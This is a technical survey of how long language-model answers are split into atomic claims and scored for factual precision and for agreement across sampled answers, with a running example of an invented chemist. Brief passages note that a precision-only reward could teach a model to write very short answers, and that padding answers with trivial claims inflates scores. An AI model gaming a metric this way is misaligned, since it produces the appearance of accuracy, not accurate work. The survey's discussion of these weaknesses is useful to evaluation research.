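# Using agreement between sampled answers to hedge or omit doubtful claims in long-form text

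## Background: claims in long answers and how their accuracy is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and either may contain false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One family of methods looks for hallucinations by sampling several answers to the same prompt and treating statements that recur across them as more likely to be true. Software can then omit the statements that don't recur or mark them as uncertain, and training can teach a model to do the same on its own. These methods are meant for long answers, such as biographies, that mix true and false statements.

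### One verdict for a whole answer

The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is a single fact. A model's answer is either right or wrong, and one number can represent how likely it is to be right. If the model refuses to answer when that number is low, the reader loses little more than an answer that was probably wrong.

A biography is harder to hedge than a short answer because it can mix many true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break machine-written biographies into single pieces of information. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 pieces, depending on the system that wrote them, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. If the model refuses to write such a biography, the reader loses the true claims along with the false ones, and if it writes the biography and adds that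 it is 60% confident, the reader still doesn't know which parts to doubt.

A single score for a whole answer can also hide errors in how confidence matches accuracy for individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested biographies written by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Using the same sampling method for both measurements, it found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 5.6 percentage points for whole answers and 10.0 for individual claims. Averaging over many claims lets overconfidence in one cancel underconfidence in another.

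Claim-level work refines an approach that trains a model to refuse whole questions. For each training question, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, took one answer from Llama 3 8B at a low temperature, a setting that makes the random draw nearly deterministic, and ten more at a high temperature. A second model sorted the ten into groups by meaning, placing two answers together when each implied the other. If group $i$ holds $|C_i|$ of the $M$ answers, the semantic entropy is

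$$SE = -\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{M}\log\frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

The entropy is 0 if ten answers all have the same meaning, and log 10, about 2.3, if each has a different meaning. Where the entropy exceeded a threshold, the researchers set the training answer to "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, they kept the model's own low-temperature answer. They then trained the model on these answers. They needed correct answers only to choose the threshold and to test the result.

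They scored each model by its distance from a perfect one, with 0 for answering everything correctly and 1 for answering everything wrongly. Training improved the score from 0.380 to 0.364 on one-sentence answers and from 0.467 to 0.428 on answers of a few words. The paper's headline reduction of up to 30.1% is relative to R-Tuning-U, an earlier method that treats two wordings of one answer as two answers. Training with that method left the model with a score of 0.521, worse than before training. The gain over the untrained model is modest, and in some runs the untrained model did better. The team suspects that its small training sets, of 2,000 questions each, limited the method's performance.

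"Long" answers in these experiments were single sentences, and Tjandra and colleagues left paragraphs and biographies to future work. The method would probably need changes to handle those. Two full biographies of the same person almost never imply each other, so ten samples would form ten groups, and the entropy would be near its maximum whether the person was famous or obscure. Claim-level methods also sample several answers, but they make a separate decision for each claim.

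### A worked example

Suppose that a user asks for a short life of a little-known (and here invented) chemist, and that the model writes: "She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg in 1931 and won a minor prize in 1968." This is the main answer, the one whose accuracy is in question. It contains four atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information:

| Claim | Statement | Truth |
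|---|---|---|
| (a) | She was a chemist | true |
| (b) | She was born in Gothenburg | true |
| (c) | She was born in 1931 | false |
| (d) | She won a minor prize in 1968 | true |

If we judge the answer as a whole, we must either mark it all wrong or accept the false year. Judging each sentence is little better, because the second sentence contains two true claims and a false one. An editor who knew the facts would change only the year, either omitting it or hedging by keeping the sentence and saying that the year is uncertain.

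### Factual precision

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true according to a reference source. For the chemist it is 3/4. Min and colleagues made this the standard measure for long answers with FActScore, which works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the list of atomic claims $A_y$ from the answer $y$.
2. For each claim, a search component retrieves passages from a knowledge source $C$, in their case Wikipedia.
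3. A model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.

The score of the answer is then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

and the score of a model is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it does not decline. The definition rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Under the equal weighting, a wrong birth year costs the chemist's biography as much as a wrong profession would.

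Biographies and Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well but not completely. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. They attributed seven of these labels to evidence from a whole page, often the absence of something the page should have mentioned if it were true, and three more to annotator mistakes. Encyclopedias tend to leave out minor prizes like the one in claim (d), so a true claim can count as an error.

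In 2023 human annotators scored the precision of model-written biographies at 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Scores are much higher now, according to O'Connor's lecture slides *Factuality* (2025). The patterns in the 2023 results are more useful here than the scores. Precision fell steeply for rarer people (from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT), and claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones.

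Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so later work mostly relies on automatic checkers. The best ones came within two percentage points of the human score, but these are average scores, in which a wrongly accepted claim offsets a wrongly rejected one. Min and colleagues warn that their checker is less reliable on individual claims, which matters when verdicts on them become training labels.

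Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A biography that stopped after "She was a chemist" would score 1/1, which is why many papers also measure recall.

FActScore treats every statement as checkable, which suits biographies better than most other writing. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an explanation that likens a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, a comparison no source could confirm. Its method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can replace "she" with a name, and it skips advice, fiction and opinion. VeriScore then sends each claim to Google Search and has a model judge it against up to ten results. The evaluation in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) keeps this procedure but runs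 it on GPT-5.

In VeriScore, human annotators judged 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". An unsupported claim under VeriScore is therefore usually one that the search results did not settle. In the chemist's case, (d) could easily end up in this category with (c).

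### The test sets

Four sets of prompts recur in this literature. The oldest is the FActScore biographies, often shortened to Bios. Each prompt is "tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 500 people, who range from famous to obscure. Wikipedia is the reference for checking the answers.

LongFact widens the range to 38 topics, with prompts written by a language model. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,280 prompts, although experiments often use fewer (1,140 in *Atomic Calibration*). LongFact's evaluator, SAFE, checks claims using Google Search.

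In *WildHallucinations* (WildHallu; Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), models write a paragraph about each of 7,917 people, places, products and other entities that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. The evidence consists of up to ten web pages on each entity, since 52% of the entities have no Wikipedia page. All 15 models tested hallucinated more on the entities without one.

FactBench contains 1,000 prompts on 150 topics from real conversations, including requests for travel itineraries and medical questions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose the prompts on which models had produced the most false or uncheckable content, so a precision figure from FactBench is not comparable with one from Bios. Their checker also has a separate "undecidable" label for claims that the evidence cannot settle. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one kind of task does not necessarily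 predict its score on another, so results on biographies alone are weak evidence of how well a method works on other kinds of answers.

### Repetition as a sign of knowledge

All these checkers need an outside source. Comparing sampled answers does not, because a model tends to repeat a fact it knows, while its guesses vary from sample to sample. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gave an early statement of this idea for whole passages and explains it by how a model picks its words. A model that has read about Messi many times gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a" and will choose it again and again. The probability after "John Smith is a" spreads over many professions, so each new sample may name a different one.

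To test the idea, the team had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, and drew 20 more samples for each. They scored each sentence separately, but annotators rated a third of the 1,908 sentences as partly inaccurate, so a single sentence could still mix true and false claims. Later methods mostly score claims instead. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline these methods share: split the main answer into units, score each unit against resampled answers to the same prompt, and, if needed, combine the scores into one for the whole answer.

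Most resampled answers would probably agree on the chemist's profession but disagree on her birth year, so (c) would get a low agreement score. However, a false claim can get a high score. If many web pages carried the wrong year, the model could have learned it firmly and would repeat 1931 every time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) accordingly claim to detect only confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors, which are a subset of hallucinations. A true claim can also get a low score, because a short biography may leave out a minor prize, as in (d), even when the prize is not in doubt.

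AUROC is one of two measures of how far such scores can be trusted. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose (c) is the only false claim, and its agreement score is lower than those of (a) and (b) but higher than that of (d). Two of the three true claims score higher than the false one, so the AUROC is 2/3.

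Calibration error measures how far the scores, read as probabilities, are from the actual rates at which claims are true. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts claims into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of true claims, weighting each bin by its size. If a bin holds 100 claims with an average score of 0.8 and 60 of them are true, its gap is 0.2.

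A method can do well on calibration and poorly on ranking, or the reverse. *Atomic Calibration* tested Llama 3 8B on LongFact and compared two scores for each claim: the model's own rating of it from 0 to 10, and the share of resampled answers that supported it. The self-rating had the lower calibration error (3.5% against 8.5%), but agreement had the better AUROC (0.773 against 0.669), which measures ranking. Dropping the weakest claims mainly requires good ranking, while printing "about 70% likely" beside a claim requires calibration.

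### Three ways to train on claim scores

A system can apply the scores after the model has written its answer, or developers can use them to train the model. The simplest kind of training is supervised fine-tuning, which Tjandra and colleagues used. Developers supply a target answer for each prompt and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable. For the chemist, the target might be the same biography without the year.

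Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one better ($y_w$) and one worse ($y_l$). Its common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr),$$

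where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability, relative to the reference copy, faster than the worse one does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back from drifting. Here the biography without 1931 could serve as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$. The preference may come from the model's own samples, which makes it an agreement label, or from a check against retrieved documents, which makes it a checked label.

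Reinforcement learning replaces the pair with a reward, a number that a program or another model assigns to any answer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward function scores each, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody has to write a target or choose a better answer in advance, but the result depends heavily on the reward. If the reward were factual precision alone, a correct answer as short as "She was a chemist" would get the maximum score, and the model would learn to write very short answers.

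## Splitting an answer into claims, and the errors this makes

The four claims in the chemist's biography were easy to list by hand. In practice, a language model writes the list, and two prompts to the same model can produce different lists from the same text. Both measures from the previous section depend on this list, because factual precision counts the claims in it and an agreement score applies to each claim as the model worded it, even where that wording differs from the answer.

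### The steps of extraction

Most extractors go through four steps, though some do several of them in one call to a model.

1. Software cuts the answer into pieces. Bouchard and colleagues use spaCy, a text-processing library, to find the sentences. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, cut long texts into chunks of about 300 characters, at paragraph or sentence boundaries where possible.
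2. A language model breaks each piece into claims. The prompt behind FActScore is one line asking for independent facts, together with eight worked examples. Seven are fixed, and a search component picks the eighth to suit the sentence at hand.
3. The model replaces pronouns and phrases like "the prize" with names, and restores details that a reader would need.
4. The model discards whatever nobody could check.

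Researchers call step 3 decontextualisation. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set two conditions for it. A reader must be able to understand the claim without the surrounding text, and the claim must mean the same alone as it does in context. For example, "Customers will receive a full refund" is clear alone, but it fails the second condition if the text promises refunds only to customers who cancel within a week. To test a claim, they prompt a model to identify the questions a reader would have on seeing it alone, and to check whether the original text clearly answers any of them. The model may add only clarifications that the text supports.

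Step 4 takes a lot of judgment, as the prompt in TriQua shows. The prompt tells the model to discard opinions, advice and predictions but keep any fact in an opinionated sentence, so "the innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". A reported opinion is kept as the fact that someone holds it. The model is also told to discard statements that information could not be found, so "I don't know the chemist's birth year" produces no claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) relies on VeriScore for the same judgment.

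### Units of different sizes

Extractors differ most in how finely they cut. The second sentence of the chemist's biography could give any of these lists:

| Unit | Result for "She was born in Gothenburg in 1931 and won a minor prize in 1968" |
|---|---|
| Sentence | the whole sentence |
| Atomic claims | she was born in Gothenburg; she was born in 1931; she won a minor prize in 1968 |
| Properties and relations | she was born; her birth was in Gothenburg; her birth was in 1931; she won a prize; the prize was minor; she won it in 1968 |
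| Claims with qualifiers | she was born in Gothenburg (time: 1931); she won a minor prize (time: 1968) |

Splitting an answer into sentences takes no language model and leaves little room for extraction errors. ACPO, a training method covered in a later section, uses sentences as its units. The drawback is that a sentence can contain several claims; Bouchard and colleagues counted about five per sentence in their data. In biographies by five models, 65% to 79% of claims were correct, depending on the model, but only 35% to 53% of sentences were. A system that deletes a sentence because of one doubtful year also deletes the true claims in that sentence.

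Other researchers define a claim using theories of grammar or logic. PredPatt, a rule-based program, uses a grammatical analysis of a sentence to extract each verb or property and the things it applies to. The fragments are often ungrammatical, so a language model has to turn them into sentences. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared PredPatt with their own method, which follows Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts are about a property of one thing or a relation between things. They rewrote FActScore's worked examples by hand to fit this pattern and kept the rest of its method much the same. In their examples, a sentence saying that the actor Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea, in 1967 becomes five claims, including "Song Kang-ho was born" and "Gongju is in South Korea".

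TriQua is designed to keep context without producing large claims. It represents a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). For a population figure, it adds qualifiers to the triple, one for the year and one for the exclusion of overseas departments. The triple and each qualifier are scored as separate units, so a wrong year makes only one unit unsupported. VeriScore, which puts all the details into one sentence, would mark the whole claim unsupported. RefChecker, an earlier system, uses triples without qualifiers and needs several of them to hold the same information.

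Liu and colleagues compared the three systems on 157 ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had checked. With their main model, TriQua's precision differed from the human figure by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua's difference rose to 9.2 when they scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single unit. TriQua was closest to the human figure with all five models they tried, but the margins were small. They tested TriQua only for checking claims against documents. The same structure could let a system compute separate agreement scores for an event and its date.

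### What each error does to an agreement score

Let $S(a)$ be the share of resampled answers that support claim $a$. Suppose that $a$ implies another claim $b$, as "she was born in Gothenburg in 1931" implies "she was born in 1931". Any answer that supports $a$ also supports $b$, so

$$S(a) \le S(b).$$

Adding detail to a claim can therefore only lower its score, while removing detail can only raise it. In practice, a model judges whether each sampled answer supports the claim, and its judgments sometimes break this rule. These effects are deduced from the definition of the score, since the experiments later in this section compare extracted claims with documents and human labels and do not measure agreement.

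A compound claim scores no higher than its weakest part. Suppose that seven of ten resampled answers place a chemist's birth in Gothenburg, three give 1931 as the year, and two of the ten give both. Scored separately, the claims get 0.7 and 0.3. Scored as one claim, they get 0.2, and a system that drops everything below 0.5 would drop the correct birthplace along with the wrong year.

Even lists that look fine-grained often contain compound claims. Wanner and colleagues ran the FActScore prompt on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's education and got nine claims, several of which repeated an earlier one and added a detail. The year 1948 appeared only in the longest claim, along with both degrees, the university and its present name. A resampled answer could give the right year but fail to support that claim because it omitted the present name.

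Vague claims can score too high. If an extractor shortens "she won a minor prize in 1968" to "she won a prize", every sampled answer that says she won any prize supports it. The high score is correct for the shortened claim, but software that applies it to the original sentence will wrongly keep a year that few samples support.

A claim that doesn't name its subject can match the wrong person. Suppose the claim "she won a prize in 1968" is about a chemist, and a resampled answer mentions a 1968 prize for the chemist's sister but none for the chemist. A judge given only the claim's text may count that answer as support.

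Losing context can also make a claim stronger. The refund claim is stronger without its condition, and "the software update fixes the bug" is stronger than the original text, which said the update could potentially fix it. Resampled answers that keep the condition or the hedge don't support the stronger claim, so a careful statement gets a low score. If the judge misses the difference, the score stays high and the overstatement passes. This matters for models that hedge, because an extractor that drops "probably" turns an appropriately hedged statement into an overconfident one.

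Extractors also add claims that aren't in the text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the extracted claim adds the year 1898 to a text that states only that Marie Curie discovered radium. Resampled answers may well confirm the year, which would credit the answer for a claim it doesn't contain. An added claim that is wrong or garbled will usually score low and make the answer look worse than it is.

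If the splitting step misses a claim, that claim gets no score. Wanner and colleagues analysed a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock's films captivate and inspire both audiences and filmmakers. The FActScore prompt extracted only two of the four claims, that the films captivate audiences and that they inspire filmmakers. A system that rebuilds the answer from high-scoring claims will lose a missed claim even if it is true, while a system that deletes low-scoring claims from the original text will keep a missed claim even if it is false.

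Over-splitting produces claims that are hardly worth checking, such as "Parasite is a film", an example from Wanner and colleagues' prompt. Almost any sample that mentions the film would support this claim. If an extractor added four true claims like this to the chemist's four, her biography's precision would rise from 3/4 to 7/8 even though the year would still be wrong. The average agreement score would probably rise too. A model can raise its scores in the same way by padding its answer with easy claims (see the section on precision and informativeness).

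Very small claims cause a different problem for methods that turn each claim into a question and compare the model's answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the model's answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can differ and all be right, which gives the true claim a low score. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The full sentence lists all her professions, so it leads to a question with one correct answer. This helps explain why question-based scoring usually worked better on sentences than on claims in their tests.

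### One set of biographies, seven extraction methods

To measure how much the extractor matters, Wanner and colleagues ran seven extraction methods on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, which Min and colleagues had released. They then used the same checker to compute factual precision against Wikipedia for every method. They also checked whether the sentence behind each claim supported it, and recomputed precision without the claims that failed.

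| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Claims that the sentence supports | Precision | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset for checking claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis supplied | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| FActScore examples, other instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% | 37.9% |
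| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| PredPatt, with a model rewriting its output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| Examples on Russell's pattern | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 35.6% |

Measured precision ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% on identical text, depending on the extractor. Most of this spread comes from PredPatt, which produced claims like "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The averages for the prompted methods differ by only 2.3 points, though the gap is 6 points for Alpaca 13B, one of the 12 models. GPT-4 had the highest precision with every prompted method but came third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and the largest Alpaca model. A gain of a few points from a new training method therefore means little unless the model was evaluated with the same extractor before and after.

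Between 2% and 14% of claims weren't supported by the sentence they were extracted from. Removing them raised average precision by 2.5 to 4.2 points, and Wanner and colleagues conclude that claims which don't match their sentence are usually absent from the reference source too. That can't fully explain the 4.2-point gain with the WiCE prompt, where the filter removed only 0.2 of 20.2 claims per biography, about 1%. Even if every removed claim was false, the precision of all claims pooled together would rise by only a third of a point. The reported average gives each biography equal weight, and the released data include refusals, which the extractors also turned into claims. Filtering probably removed many of those claims, so much of the gain may not come from ordinary biographies.

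Higher precision also doesn't mean that extraction is better. Wanner and colleagues prefer to count the claims per biography that the source sentence supports. By that count, their Russell-style examples did best, with 42.3 claims against 31.7 for the FActScore prompt. But trivial claims and near-repeats raise the count as much as useful claims do, so all nine of the overlapping Nash claims would add to it.

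### Error rates in newer extractors

Wanner and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 model for extraction. Liu and colleagues tested the three systems with a much newer one, Qwen3.5-397B, on the biographies and on 200 GPT-4 answers from LongFact, whose topics include business, psychology and virology. Two judge models looked for claims that the source text didn't support, and for claims with references that the text could have resolved but the extractor had not. Each range gives the verdicts of the two judges:

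| Extractor | Unsupported, biographies | Unsupported, LongFact | Unresolved references, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.5–0.8% | 7.1–9.4% | 7.6–8.7% |
| VeriScore | 0.4–0.9% | 3.0–4.3% | 2.0–3.2% |
| TriQua | 0.4–0.9% | 1.5–2.0% | 4.6–5.9% |

Unsupported claims were rare in biographies, but the systems differed on LongFact, where bare triples did worst. VeriScore left the fewest references unresolved, but Liu and colleagues inspected its output and found that it sometimes added context the source did not contain. TriQua had the fewest unsupported claims but left more references unresolved than VeriScore. It also makes an error of its own, giving a qualifier the wrong label or attaching it to the wrong thing, which the judges found in 1.1% to 2.2% of facts with qualifiers.

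These figures come from two models judging model output, and the judges often disagreed about which claims were bad. The figures also leave out some errors that matter for agreement. The judges accepted a claim that had lost its date as long as the core statement survived, so a vague claim could pass, and neither check covered missed claims.

Models make more errors when splitting harder text, especially by missing claims. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into claims. On discharge summaries, which cover a whole hospital stay, OpenAI's o1-mini wrote 1.55 claims per sentence and Llama 3 8B wrote 0.60. On these summaries, 97% of GPT-4o's claims followed from the note, but together they implied only 79% of the note's sentences. Clinicians judged only one of 20 claim lists complete, and the lists for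 some long notes had gaps despite containing more than 200 claims. A typical long answer should lose less than this, because the models date from 2024 and doctors' shorthand is harder to split than a chatbot's prose.

### Repairs and what they cost

Wanner and colleagues recommend filtering by entailment, in which a model checks whether the source sentence supports each claim and discards the claim if it doesn't. In their study this check took 250 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for extracting the claims. The filter removes invented claims and claims that leave out a condition from the sentence. It can't recover claims that the extraction missed, and it keeps compound and vague claims because the sentence supports them. It would remove few claims from biographies, where the judges in Liu and colleagues' test found fewer than 1% of claims unsupported.

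Decontextualising fixes claims with missing subjects. *DecMetrics* describes two ways to do it. Software can work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to, or a language model can rewrite the claim using its context. Some systems, including the SAFE checker, make this a separate step, which adds work for each claim. VeriScore and TriQua include it in the extraction prompt, which avoids the extra work.

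The larger problem is that adding context adds detail, which by the inequality above can only lower the agreement score. Suppose a rewriter turns "she won a minor prize in 1968" into "the Gothenburg chemist, born in 1931, won a minor prize in 1968", and the birth year is wrong. The true claim now contains an error, and only samples that repeat the year will support it. The best rewrite adds just enough to identify the person, usually the name. Liu and colleagues describe Molecular Facts, a 2024 method, as aiming for this kind of minimal addition.

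Merging claims can correct for repeats and over-splitting. TriQua counts a repeated unit once. For example, if a text says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, the club may appear as a qualifier on both trophies but should be counted only once. Removing such repeats reduced TriQua's average gap from the human precision figures from 8.5 to 8.2 points. Some agreement methods also merge claims across all the resampled answers, which requires splitting every sample as well as the main answer. Bouchard and colleagues estimate that this takes about 3m + 1 extra model calls for m samples, compared with m + 1 when only the main answer is split. With ten samples, that is about 31 calls instead of 11. Merging related claims into larger ones would help question-based scoring with cases like Katherine Ryan's professions, but it would also create compound claims again.

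Splitting can also be unnecessary. On CLEARFACTS, a benchmark of short claims that come with their evidence, Liu and colleagues found that a model judging each claim whole scored 86.2 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The same model scored 85.9 with TriQua's splitting, 83.6 with VeriScore's and 81.1 with RefChecker's. The team read 50 cases in which TriQua had rejected a claim that the benchmark and the whole-claim judge both accepted. Bad splitting caused only four of these rejections. In 20, TriQua's check of a component was too strict, and a single rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. In another 23, the component check caught a flaw in the claim that the whole-claim judge missed, such as overstating the evidence.

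## Scoring a claim by its support in resampled answers

Once an extractor has listed the claims in the main answer, a scorer estimates how well the model's other answers to the same prompt support each one. Scorers may count supporting answers, group matching claims from all the answers, analyse a network of claims and answers, or ask the model directly about each claim. They differ in how much computation they need and in how they treat a resampled answer that doesn't address the claim. In the formulas below, $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the $m$ resampled answers, $a$ is a claim, and $N$ is the number of claims in the main answer.

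### Counting the answers that support a claim

The simplest scorer computes $S(a)$ from the previous section by having a judge decide whether each resampled answer supports the claim and averaging the verdicts:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_j \Rightarrow a].$$

The arrow means "supports", and the bracket is 1 if the judge agrees and 0 if not. SelfCheckGPT scored whole sentences this way, by prompting a model to judge whether the sampled answer supports the sentence. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues use the same kind of yes-or-no prompt for atomic claims in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They draw the samples at temperature 1, because a temperature near zero would produce almost the same answer every time and push every score towards 1.

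A small natural language inference (NLI) model can replace the prompt. It reads two texts and outputs the probability that the first implies the second ($p_e$), the probability that it contradicts the second ($p_c$), and the probability that it does neither. Averaging $p_e$ over the samples gives a graded version of $S(a)$. LUQ, a method from 2024, uses a ratio instead:

$$S_{\text{LUQ}}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p_e(y_j,a)}{p_e(y_j,a)+p_c(y_j,a)}.$$

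The original LUQ scores sentences, and its variant LUQ-atomic scores claims. NLI models handle long texts poorly, so another variant, LUQ-pair, also cuts each resampled answer into sentences. It compares the sentence under review with every sentence in the sample and keeps only the best match. With $\eta$ standing for whichever agreement measure the system uses, the score for a sentence $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{s' \in y_j}\eta(s',s).$$

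Scores also depend on whether the main answer counts as one of the samples. Jiang and colleagues include it, so every claim has at least one supporting answer and the lowest possible score with five answers is 0.2. A threshold tuned with the main answer included would be too high for a system that excludes it. The worked example below excludes it.

### When an answer leaves the matter out

Suppose we draw ten new answers about the chemist. All ten call her a chemist. Eight place her birth in Gothenburg, one names another city and one gives no birthplace. Three give 1931 as her birth year, five give 1933 and two give no year. One includes the minor prize of 1968, and nine include nothing about prizes. An answer is silent on a claim if it neither supports nor contradicts it, and there are at least three ways to treat silence:

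| Claim | Support / contradict / silent | Silence counts as non-support | Silent answers left out | Silence counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She was a chemist (true) | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (b) Born in Gothenburg (true) | 8 / 1 / 1 | 0.8 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.9 |
| (c) Born in 1931 (false) | 3 / 5 / 2 | 0.3 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 0.5 |
| (d) Won a minor prize in 1968 (true) | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0.1 | 1/1 = 1.0 | 1.0 |

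$S(a)$ counts an answer that doesn't address a claim's subject as not supporting the claim. This assumes that a model which knows a fact will put it into nearly every answer, which is reasonable for a profession but not for a minor prize. The score is the share of answers that address the subject multiplied by the share of those that support the claim. For the birth year this is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, and for the prize it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The prize scores lower than the false year only because few answers mention prizes, so a system that drops everything below 0.2 would delete the true claim about the prize and keep the false year.

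Leaving silent answers out removes that penalty, but it assumes that the few answers that address a matter show what the model would write if it always addressed it. With only one such answer, that assumption has almost no basis. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, in which Llama 3.3 70B called him an architect and invented a firm for him. None of the model's four other answers supported the firm. If none contradicted it either, leaving out the silent answers would give the invention a perfect score of 1/1.

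A standard correction for small counts adds one imaginary supporting answer and one imaginary contradicting answer before dividing. The prize would then score 2/3 and the birth year 4/10. This makes a score based on one answer less extreme, but the invented firm would also score 2/3.

If samples that don't mention a claim are counted as agreeing with it, the method relies on other samples to contradict false claims. A person has only one birth year, so answers that give a different year contradict the claimed one. But a person can win any number of awards, so other answers usually wouldn't contradict an invented award.

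LUQ's ratio doesn't fully exclude silent answers from the average. When an answer is silent, $p_e$ and $p_c$ are both small, and the ratio depends on their relative size. If $p_e$ is 0.02 and $p_c$ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.67, and if the values are swapped, it is 0.33. This nearly arbitrary number still enters the average. If the nine silent answers average 0.5, claim (d) scores (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. This may partly explain why plain $p_e$ ranked claims better than the ratio in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, which the next section covers.

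### Grouping the claims of all the samples

Counting starts from the claims in the main answer, so it can't find a better claim that the main answer lacks. Atomic Self-Consistency, another method from 2024, pools the claims of all the samples, groups those with the same meaning, and scores a claim by the size of its group. If $G(a)$ is the group that contains $a$, a version that counts each answer only once is

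$$S_{\text{group}}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : \text{some claim of } y_j \text{ is in } G(a)\,\}.$$

Counting answers instead of claims matters when one answer repeats a fact, for instance in its opening and its conclusion.

With perfect grouping, the chemist's claims score 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as with plain counting, and a sampled answer that doesn't mention a claim still lowers that claim's score. But the pool also contains "she was born in 1933", with a score of 0.5, so a system that rebuilds its answer from the pool could replace the year (see the section on removing or rewriting claims).

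Grouping is rarely perfect, because one statement can support another without meaning the same thing. For example, "she was born in Gothenburg, Sweden" supports claim (b) but is not equivalent to it, so a strict grouping would separate the two and both would lose support. A loose grouping based on similar wording could put "born in 1931" and "born in 1933" together, which would raise the false year's support from 0.3 to 0.8.

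Jiang and colleagues use a language model to merge the lists of claims one at a time, adding only the claims that the combined list doesn't already imply. The result depends on the order. If "she won a prize" comes before "she won a minor prize in 1968", both stay on the list, but in the opposite order only the detailed claim does. Merging removes repeats without counting them, so Jiang and colleagues need another step to measure support.

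### Scoring claims on a graph

Jiang and colleagues draw a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each resampled answer and each distinct claim is a point, and a link joins an answer to a claim if the answer supports it. These are the only links. They then score each claim by its centrality, a term from network analysis for how important a point is to the graph.

The simplest kind is degree centrality, the number of links a point has. Let $A_{au}$ be 1 if claim $a$ has a link to point $u$, and 0 otherwise. Since a claim's only links are to the answers that support it,

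$$C_D(a) = \sum_u A_{au} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_j \Rightarrow a] = m\,S(a).$$

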